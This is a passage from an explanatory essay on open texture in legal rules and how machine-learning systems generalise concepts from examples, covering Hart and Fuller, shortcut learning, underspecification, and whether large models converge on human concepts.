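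*Riggs* also supports less than Dworkin needs. Both the majority and the dissenting judge thought the statute's words were clear, so the case shows a principle overriding clear text, not settling what an unclear word covers. According to Schauer, courts have also let many beneficiaries inherit although they were in some way responsible for the death. Dworkin could answer that the principle weighed less in those cases. But he would then have to explain what makes one judge's weighing correct and another's incorrect, and the legal record may not always determine this.

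### Did Hart mean what Waismann meant?

Hart adopted the phrase "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* and cited Waismann in an endnote. But Hart's examples are much more ordinary than Waismann's cat that comes back from the dead. Hart wrote about bicycles, which any council could have thought of while drafting the rule. Schauer compares such cases to dusk under a law that requires headlights after dark. Everyone knows in advance that dusk will be a borderline case, so this is familiar vagueness. Hart also used the phrase "vagueness or 'open texture'", which leaves it unclear whether he saw a difference.

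Thornton concludes that Hart and Waismann described different phenomena for different purposes. Waismann was attacking a theory of meaning, while Hart wanted to explain why courts have to interpret laws when their general language does not cover a particular situation. Thornton blames some of the confusion on the English translation. The German phrase *Porosität der Begriffe* explicitly refers to concepts, but "open texture" omits that word, which makes it easy to apply the phrase to rules or to the law as a whole.

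Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, argues by contrast that Waismann and Hart described essentially the same phenomenon. Waismann needed bizarre examples to show that even the most careful definition could fail, while ordinary ones were enough for Hart to show that judges cannot apply rules mechanically. Zeifert also points out that Waismann counted "intelligent" as open-textured without giving a bizarre example. Foreseeability is a matter of degree, so any line between Waismann's cases and Hart's would be arbitrary.

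Zeifert attributes the remaining difference between Waismann and Hart to the direction of their questions. Waismann described a thing and asked what to call it, and people can usually find a name unless the thing is very odd. Hart started with a word in a rule and asked what it covered, and even a small departure from the standard case can make the answer doubtful.

This works well for bicycles and giant cats, but less well for Fuller's truck. Schauer separates the open texture of language from that of law, and illustrates the first with the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that suddenly explodes. We would not know what to call it, and that uncertainty about the word would make a statute protecting goldfinches uncertain too. But people can agree that Fuller's truck is a vehicle and still doubt whether the law should keep it out. Hart's indeterminacy of aim can produce this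 kind of doubt, and it has no close counterpart in Waismann's account of words. Thornton therefore seems right that Hart's idea is not simply Waismann's applied to statutes, even if the two overlap.

### How precedent narrows the penumbra

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts generally follow earlier decisions on the same point, called precedents. If a court with enough authority decides that a bicycle is a vehicle under the park rule, the next cyclist can no longer argue that the question is open. The decision has moved bicycles from the penumbra into the core, and later decisions may do the same for roller skates or move toy cars outside the rule. Courts settle the word's application one case at a time, without having to write a complete definition.

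A precedent gives less guidance when a new case only partly resembles the earlier one. If bicycles are forbidden but wheelchairs are allowed, a judge can compare an electric mobility scooter to either. Hart quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who called this the "competition of opposite analogies". The judge cannot determine from past results which resemblance matters.

A judge applying a ban on vehicles in a park could look for features that all the past cases share, but this can go badly wrong. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) gives an example in which every object courts have counted as a vehicle was normally used on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. A judge who used these features as the test would ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there.

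A judge also cannot safely rely on a precedent about a different law. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover an aeroplane. Hart mentions that decisions of this kind might be justified because a criminal law should have the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person. That reason has little to do with whether a pilot may land on a lawn where people are picnicking.

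Courts can also change a judge-made rule that seemed settled. If "no vehicles in the park" were such a rule, Schauer expects that a court faced with Fuller's truck would change it to something like "no vehicles except war memorials". Hart believed that all legal rules are open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Schauer thinks this is true of the common law but not of law in general, since a legal system can deny judges the power to add exceptions.

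### What people do when text and purpose conflict

Hart and Fuller both relied on readers' reactions to invented cases, and psychologists and philosophers have since tested those reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes experiments that Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida published in 2020. The experiments compared cases that broke a rule's text with cases that defeated its purpose.

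In one experiment, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs to stop them bothering customers. Of the volunteers, 97 per cent said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48 per cent said that a guide dog did, and 7 per cent said that a goldfish did.

Another 200 volunteers judged four rules, including Hart's park rule and a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wanted to keep it clean. The researchers varied text and purpose separately. Wearing brand-new shoes indoors breaks the text of the ban without dirtying the floor, while walking in with muddy bare feet dirties the floor without breaking the text. The estimated probability that a participant would see a violation was 62 per cent for cases like the new shoes and 22 per cent for cases like the muddy feet. Both text and purpose affected the answers, but text mattered more, which favours Hart. Participants with legal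 training showed the same pattern.

People's answers also depended on what else they were asked. In a further experiment with 364 people, some participants judged only whether the person had broken the rule, or judged that and whether he had broken its text. Their average agreement that he had broken the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, was almost the same for cases like the new shoes (3.46) and cases like the muddy feet (3.54). Other participants also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, and their averages were 4.58 for cases like the new shoes and 3.45 for cases like the muddy feet. The researchers suggest that people normally mix some moral judgement into the idea of breaking a rule, but keep the two apart when they can express their disapproval separately. If so, the other questions participants answered in the earlier experiment may partly explain their strong preference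 for text.

These participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and their judgments bound no one. Later studies summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that a rule's text generally has more influence than its purpose, and that lawyers rely on the text more than other people do. Laypeople relied more on text when researchers paid them to coordinate their answers. This gives some support to Schauer's case for formalism, because people who need to predict one another's decisions have a reason to stick to the words. Time pressure made people give more weight to a rule's purpose, at least when the purpose was morally good.

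The encyclopedia cites the legal scholar Kevin Tobia's work on ordinary meaning as evidence that people consider context even when they judge what a rule such as "no vehicles may enter the park" literally covers. Counting how many people follow the text therefore doesn't fully separate Hart's view from Fuller's, since some of the context Fuller cared about may already have affected what they took the words to mean.

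## What does a system learn when it learns a concept from examples?

A judge who looks only at what past vehicles had in common may reach an absurd result, but she can notice the mistake because she knows what parks are for. A machine-learning program usually gets only the cases and their labels, so it has less information than she does.

### Sixteen kinds of button

Suppose an engineer wants a program to sort buttons into "keep" and "discard". Each button is red or blue, round or square, large or small, and shiny or dull, so there are 16 possible kinds. In the training examples, every button to keep is red, round, large and shiny, and every button to discard is blue, square, small and dull. Even a million such examples would cover only two of the 16 kinds.

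The examples fix the answers for those two kinds. Each of the other 14 could be labelled either way, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 complete labellings fit the training data perfectly. For any unseen kind, such as a red button that is square, small and dull, half of these labellings give "keep" and half give "discard", so counting them gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Most of the labellings follow no pattern a person would recognise, but four of them are short rules: keep the red buttons, the round ones, the large ones or the shiny ones. These four rules never all agree about an unseen kind of button, because it always shares at least one feature with each of the training kinds. If the engineer adds a red, square, small, dull button labelled "keep", that rules out every short rule except the colour rule, but 8,192 labellings still fit. She would have to show the program all 16 kinds to leave only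 one labelling, and then there would be no new kinds to classify.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls this sort of training set "diagonal" because, in a table with colours along one side and shapes along the other, the examples would all lie on the diagonal. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's imaginary "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) have a similar pattern. To generalise beyond the examples, a learning method needs an inductive bias, which is anything that makes it favour some answers over others that fit the examples equally well.

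### Green and grue

Goodman's word "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), shows that people face the problem too. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are green, one first dug up in 2101 will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

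Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words a speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". He instead favored "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions, while nobody has used "grue" in any.

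One of the 16,384 labellings follows a grue-like rule, which keeps a button if it is red and of a kind in the training data, or if it is blue and of any other kind. This rule fits the examples as well as "keep the red ones" does. The program has no history of using the word "red", so if it learns the ordinary rule, the reason must be how engineers built and trained it.

Goodman's puzzle differs from Waismann's because people can settle the question about emeralds by waiting until 2101 and looking. They could know everything about an unseen button, however, and still have to decide whether to keep it.

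### What breaks the tie

A trained program normally gives an answer for all 16 kinds. Its answers depend partly on its architecture (the arrangement of its adjustable settings and the connections between them) and on the optimiser (the procedure that changes those settings during training). In some simple models, many combinations of settings fit the data perfectly, and a common optimiser that starts from zero ends at the combination with the smallest values. Pretraining, which is earlier training on a large general collection of data, can also affect the answers, because a network that has already learned to separate round things from square ones may learn the shape rule more easily.

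Neural networks also tend to favour simple features, which is called simplicity bias. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured it with a training set much like the buttons. They used pictures of simple coloured shapes in three classes, where colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that combined features from different classes, such as the colour of one with the shape of another.

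The answers mostly followed colour. The researchers trained three types of network, ten times each from different random starting points. When they scored the answers by colour, accuracy was near 100 per cent for every type. For two of the types, accuracy scored by any other feature was about 33 per cent, which is chance with three classes. The third type also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the matched features, the answers followed size more than any other feature.

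The researchers measured each feature's simplicity by finding the smallest network that could learn to label the training pictures by that feature with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable settings, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the match by how many of a network's possible settings produce each rule. According to earlier theoretical work, the probability that randomly chosen settings produce a rule *f* is at most roughly 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the rule's shortest description, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* positive. Each extra unit of length lowers this limit by the same factor. Many more settings produce a colour rule than an orientation rule, so training is more likely to end at a colour rule.

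Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so the researchers used network size as a stand-in. "Simple" here therefore means simple for a particular family of networks. They also estimated how far they could disturb a network that used one feature before further training led it to another. This estimate ranked the features in the order colour, shape, size, orientation, which reverses two of them. The explanation seems right in outline, but it does not predict every preference.

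### When a simple feature is a shortcut

Nobody had intended the classes in this experiment to depend on shape, so the networks did not make a mistake by following colour. If the researchers had intended that, following colour would have been shortcut learning, which is reliance on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but is not what people meant the program to recognise. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a network that learns "keyboard" from photographs in which nearly every keyboard is next to a monitor. If someone edits out the keyboard and leaves the monitor, the network's score for "keyboard" can stay high.

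The same bias helps when new cases come from the same source as the training examples, because simple rules are then more likely to keep working. Without it, a large network could fit the examples with a rule that fails on new cases. The bias becomes a problem when features that occurred together in the training examples no longer do.

Later work suggests that the preference is a default that engineers can change. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several networks together and penalised them for relying on the same features. Some of the networks found useful features that ordinary training had ignored. The researchers still needed other information to choose among the networks. For instance, shape is usually a better guide than background for recognising birds, but colour or texture may be the right choice for traffic signs.

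A few mixed examples can supply some of that information. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a program that learns to tell women from men in photographs of celebrities. Half the photographs show blonde women, 40 per cent dark-haired men, 7 per cent dark-haired women and 3 per cent blond men. A program that used only hair colour would be right 90 per cent of the time, but always wrong about the two smaller groups. A method called Group DRO trains the program to reduce its error on whichever group it currently does worst on, so relying on hair colour alone is no longer good enough. Someone has to identify the groups first, and the method cannot help if the smaller groups are missing from the photographs.

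### Equal scores and different behaviour

Engineers usually check a trained program on held-out examples, which they set aside from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (the whole procedure that produces a program) underspecified if it can return many different programs that do equally well on held-out examples. Those programs may behave very differently once people use them elsewhere, and the check can miss this.

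One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. At first, when nearly everyone is susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first, compared with under 5 per cent in the second. The forecast can therefore depend on the starting value of D the engineer happened to choose for the fitting procedure.

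D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous, and one program for diagnosing lesions relied heavily on the ink. Since the marks reflect a doctor's judgement, a program that ignored them might do worse on the held-out photographs, so any program trained to get the best score would tend to have the same fault. In an underspecified case, a program with the right rule could score just as well, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the engineer gets that program.

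The researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs not used in training, the networks' average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

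They also used a collection of pictures that show familiar objects in unusual settings. On average, two networks disagreed on 51 per cent of these pictures and 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the networks were wrong about most of the unusual pictures and there are many ways to be wrong. But accuracy also varied between networks by more than chance errors would explain. Larger networks with more pretraining were much more accurate and disagreed less, but they still disagreed on 25 per cent of the unusual pictures and 9 per cent of the ordinary ones.

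A language model called BERT showed similar variation. Researchers pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. All the resulting models did about equally well on the standard test. But when the sentences mentioned a profession and a man or a woman, the correlation between a model's scores and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

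### Definition, prototype and decision boundary

These results suggest that two networks can agree on nearly every familiar case after learning different things. Whether they have learned the same concept depends on what a concept is, and the main accounts of concepts predict different behaviour in odd cases, such as Waismann's gigantic cat.

In the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The giant animal is not a cat if the list for "cat" includes a maximum size, but otherwise it may well be one. Whether something falls under the concept is a yes-or-no matter, unless one of the conditions is itself unclear. The account's main weakness is that people use most words without being able to give such a list. Wittgenstein's example was "game", which covers chess, patience and children throwing a ball at a wall.

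In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others found that people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. This led to prototype theory, according to which a concept is a summary of its typical members and a thing belongs to the extent that it resembles them. The theory predicts that people will be slow to decide whether the giant cat is a cat, and will disagree about it, because it resembles ordinary cats in everything but size.

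Resemblance also depends on how much each feature counts. If the four features count equally, four unseen kinds of button are closer to the ones to keep, four are closer to the ones to discard, and six are exactly halfway between. Giving colour double weight settles all six, but giving shape double weight also settles them and sorts some of them differently. The theory also has trouble with exact concepts. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, although they know that every odd number is fully odd.

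The most literal description of what a trained classifier learns is a decision boundary. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space, and the boundary divides the points for "cat" from the rest. On this description, the classifier gives a definite answer for the giant cat, and even for a picture of television static. That answer depends on where the boundary runs in a region without training examples, which may vary with the random seed. The classifier may also give an odd case a confident score, since Mucsányi and colleagues note that models tend to be confident about data unlike any they have seen. An ordinary classifier has no separate output for an open question, whereas a person can say that she doesn't know what to call the animal.

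### Early attempts in law

Researchers in AI and law met the same difficulties in the late 1980s, when they tried to write programs that could apply statutes. A program can follow a rule about vehicles only if somebody tells it whether a scooter is one. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, report that people usually divide the attempts to deal with this problem into rule-based, case-based and statistical systems.

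A rule-based program covering the British Nationality Act left open-textured questions to its user. Other researchers encoded an expert's judgement or wrote competing rules. The case-based system HYPO compared a new trade secrets dispute with past cases and produced arguments for each side, including counterexamples and hypothetical variations. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, thought none of these methods had fully succeeded. They also needed an expert to analyse the concept first, and then a great deal of skilled work.

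Neural networks seemed to avoid that work, because they needed only a set of decided cases. Critics objected that the networks gave verdicts without reasons, which might be acceptable for recognising speech but not for refusing someone a benefit. Supporters hoped to recover the reasons by examining a trained network. According to Verheij, Bench-Capon investigated whether it is possible to learn the rationale behind decisions from the cases alone.

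Bench-Capon invented a benefit with six conditions for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. One condition was pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Another required the hospital to be less than 50 miles away for an in-patient and 50 miles or more for an out-patient. He trained neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 generated cases, half of them eligible, each with 52 irrelevant facts added. The networks classified about 99 per cent of new cases correctly.

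He then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks treated almost everyone as old enough, and the third put the threshold much too low. All three ignored the condition about distance. They could still do well because an ineligible claimant usually failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon calculated that a network trained to apply only four of the six conditions would misclassify just 25 of the 2,400 cases. When he tested the networks on claimants who failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent.

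Training on claimants who failed only one condition helped a good deal, although the age thresholds the network learned were still about 15 years too low. Bench-Capon could prepare those cases only because he already knew the conditions. In an open-textured area of law, nobody would have such a list to check the network against. As he pointed out, a rule hidden from the network gave every claimant a right answer, so the benefit was not open-textured. The experiment therefore shows that a network can score highly while missing a condition, but it doesn't show how a network treats a case that the law leaves undecided.

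Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and got similar results. Their networks classified about 99 per cent of ordinary cases correctly, but only 50 to 53 per cent of cases that tested the age or distance condition alone. With 50,000 training cases instead of 2,400, scores on these two tests rose only to between 60 and 67 per cent. Training on 50,000 cases in which ineligible claimants failed just one condition worked much better, and a network with one hidden layer scored above 97 per cent on both tests.

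They also trained networks on part of the real Dutch law on when a person must repair damage. Each case had ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them were almost perfect, but a simple lookup table would have done as well. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about 35 per cent of the possible cases, still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary tests. But in cases that met every condition except that the law could hold the person responsible for the act, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly found a duty to repair 87.5 per cent of the time.

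## Do large models end up with the concepts people have?

The networks that learned a pension rule or sorted coloured shapes saw a narrow range of examples, and many different rules fitted them. A large model trained on billions of sentences or pictures has to fit far more. Some researchers expect that so few ways of dividing up the world will fit all this data that different models will end up with roughly the same concepts. They also expect these to be the concepts people already have.

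### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth divided this expectation into three claims in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). The first is that for most physical systems, the information about one part that matters far away fits into a short summary. The second is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, which he calls natural abstractions. The third is that a wide variety of learners, including AI systems, will find roughly the same ones.

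The molecules of a gas in a box collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about their positions, so a list of those positions soon becomes useless for prediction. But collisions don't change the total energy or the number of molecules. Those two numbers and the volume of the box are enough to predict the pressure on the walls an hour later, and a machine with the full list of positions could do no better than a physicist with those three numbers.

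Let X be the details of one part of the world, Y the details of a distant part, and f(X) a summary of X. If P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), someone who knows f(X) cannot predict Y any better by learning the rest of X. Noise in whatever lies between the two parts usually wipes out the effect of the remaining details on Y, so f(X) can be much shorter than X.

Information can also count as an abstraction because it turns up in many places. Examining one tree teaches us about the many others like it, but if the earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its DNA would predict nothing elsewhere. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review and critique of Wentworth's work, calls one mathematical account of this kind the Redundant Information Hypothesis and treats it as separate from the claim that many learners use similar abstractions.

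In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says the hypothesis covers "most human concepts". He does not expect every mind to use every abstraction; for example, a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would have no concept of snow. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a procedure for finding the abstractions in any environment so that researchers could compare them with human ones. Theoretical work continues, but Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten researchers work on it full-time. Most of the relevant measurements come from machine learning and cognitive science.

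### Do models resemble one another?

A network's representation of a picture or sentence is the list of numbers the network computes from it. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. Comparing the lists number by number is not useful, because the same position may stand for different things in each network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and measured what share of them were the same.

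Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a broad set of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weak ones did. They also gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, even though it had learned only from text. Huh and colleagues conjectured that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that a bias toward simplicity steers networks away from needlessly complicated alternatives.

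The agreement between language and vision was still modest, reaching 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why some similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental similarity when the sample of inputs is small. They also have more layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

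To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled pairs rarely reached. The neighbour measure needed little correction. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, the expected score by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for any one pair of layers. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but it means the two models share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

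Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. After correction, CKA, a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities in two models, was less correlated with the language model's capability, falling from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models were more alike in which pictures they placed next to each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because models that matched on the whole arrangement would also match on neighbours, but not necessarily the reverse.

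Other researchers have since tried to work out how much convergence remains. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable settings, and found that untrained networks, whose settings are random, scored higher on CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes a substantial part of the convergence to shared architecture. Given what Gröger and colleagues found, the result may also be a reason for caution about uncorrected CKA scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflicting results to the measures' different standards of sameness. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) acknowledges that there is also no consensus about what the models are converging to.

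### Picking the odd one out

Models could resemble one another without resembling people. Psychologists compare models with people by showing three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and asking which is the odd one out. From enough answers, they can build a map that places things people treat as similar close together. The largest collection of human answers, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects.

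Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgments from models, covering the same number of objects. The resulting maps had 66 interpretable dimensions and grouped objects much as people do. They also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as places and faces. Du and colleagues say the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

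Models that broadly resemble people in this way can still differ from them greatly in detail. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues separated judgments that compare things from broadly different categories, judgments that compare things within one category, and judgments that test where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the percentage of trials on which vision models chose the same odd one out as most people. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

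| Judgment | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| At a category boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Before fine-tuning, many of the models were about as good as people at finding the boundary of a category. They were much worse at judging how whole categories relate to each other. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their texture, colour or background was similar. Two Google models that also handle text, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

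The fine-tuning closed most of the gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model to imitate the human judgments in THINGS, used it to label a much larger set of picture triplets, and trained the other models on those labels. Afterwards, the models agreed with the majority on broad categories more closely than people agreed with each other.

Fine-tuning also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. People take longer over some triplets than others, which suggests that they find those triplets harder. For the broad categories, the correlation between people's response times and the models' uncertainty was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and about 0.5 afterwards. A model that is uncertain where people hesitate would be useful for open-textured concepts, although a hard triplet of familiar objects differs from a case nobody has considered.

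Training seems to matter more than size. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 openly available models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects, such as "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were closer to people than those without such training, while the number of parameters had little influence. The researchers repeated their analyses with 213 words for emotions. Part of the advantage may come from handling the question format better, since a model without instruction training may represent lions as similar to tigers and still answer such questions badly.

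*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. The larger models' ratings were more like people's, but size explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity, and five models is a small sample for identifying a trend.

### Robins, penguins and bandages

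A person's concept of a bird includes a sense that a robin is a better example than a penguin. Prototype theory is based on this observation. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for the same sense of typicality in more than 40 language models. They used classic psychological experiments in which people had rated 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated a dress as typical clothing, for instance, and a plaster as much less typical.

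The researchers first grouped the items by the models' representations of the words, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times larger.

They then checked whether "robin" lay closer to "bird" than "penguin" did, and whether such distances followed people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT again did better, at 0.38. The layers that best separated categories matched the ratings even less closely than the vectors a model assigns to single words before it processes a sentence.

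This is weaker evidence about current chatbots than it sounds. Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring distances between words inside the model, not by asking it whether a penguin is a typical bird. A model could store that knowledge in another form and still answer correctly. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

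They concluded that models compress categories more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. Some of the difference in efficiency seems to come from the method. Their score penalises groups whose members are spread out, and they formed the models' groups, but not the human categories, with a procedure that reduces this spread.

Studies of particular kinds of language also find an uneven match. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on sentences involving sarcasm and recent slang. An older comparison, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that people's concepts had much the same structure however researchers tested them, but a language model's could vary with the task. If that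 is still true of newer models, a good match on one test may not carry over to another.

### What ordinary cases leave open

Nearly all these comparisons use things that people already know how to classify, so even a perfect match would not show that a model extends a concept to new cases as people do. Suppose researchers compare two models on a thousand families in which the same woman supplied the ovum and carried the child. One model has learned that a mother is the woman who supplied the ovum, and the other that she is the woman who carried the child. The models will pick out the same woman in every family and may score as identical on a similarity test, but they will still disagree about Anna and Beth.

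Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If a system's internal state occurs in response to cats and also to a few small dogs at dusk, it might stand for cats and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly stand for anything that is either a cat or a small dog at dusk. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence for convergence cannot decide between such possibilities, because two systems could have similar internal structures whichever is true. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations to perform tasks.

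There is some evidence that a closer match with people helps models in new cases. After Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human-like judgments, the models did better on pictures of varieties absent from training. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. People could agree about what those pictures showed, so the models had become better at following unstated intentions. The tests contained no undetermined cases, which could not be scored for accuracy.

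### From trees to consent

The evidence is strongest for concrete objects, and it may not extend to the concepts that matter most in a rule or a model spec. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* suggested that the concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" also depends on human instincts, which came from a long and accidental evolutionary history. A learner without that history would have little reason to arrive at the same concept of justice by studying the physical world. Another commenter distinguished the claim that some abstractions are useful from the much stronger claim that only one set of them is. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators and modern sailors each cross the sea using spatial concepts that the other finds very hard to understand.

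Huh and colleagues recognised a similar limit, that two models cannot converge if they receive fundamentally different information. For example, a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also noted that developers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds would work as well.

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that language models learn about justice from an enormous amount of human writing and do not have to derive it from physics. To predict what people write about harm or consent, a model needs some grasp of how people use those words. Wentworth agreed that a concept can become natural because enough influential agents use it, since anyone predicting their behaviour then needs it too. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) gives this reply some support. It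 compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models matched people less well on touch, movement and other bodily experience, but they matched well in areas such as emotion, so abstractness alone does not prevent a language model from learning a concept.

Wentworth's other reply, on ambiguity, is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no two are almost the same. If so, pointing approximately at one is enough to identify it unambiguously. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples, and why they can later discover new facts about what it names. For example, when scientists found that wood consists of cells, nobody concluded that the things they had called trees were something else.

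If he is right, a learner can ignore the thousands of pointless labellings that fitted the buttons. But several different abstractions may still fit the same word. For example, supplying an ovum and carrying a child both fit ordinary uses of "mother".

American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, owners could have used this rule to forbid flights, so lawmakers changed it. They needed a view about how much people should be able to travel to do this, not a better understanding of land or air. Ordinary cases of consent combine a clear "yes", an understanding of what is involved and freedom from pressure. Similarly, even if a model had learned all three concepts exactly as people have them, that would not settle whether a woman with dementia consents when she cheerfully accepts a treatment she refused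 in writing ten years earlier.

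## How can one learned concept split into incompatible readings?

Consent and death each involve several conditions that ordinarily occur together but can separate in a new case. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) points out that before the twentieth century, people could define death as the moment the heart stopped. Someone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and the brain began to decay, so the definition was easy to check and seldom wrong. But a heart-transplant patient now loses their heartbeat during surgery and may be out of bed the next day. A police robot that had learned the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and they would have to change the definition again if someone learned to rebuild a brain.

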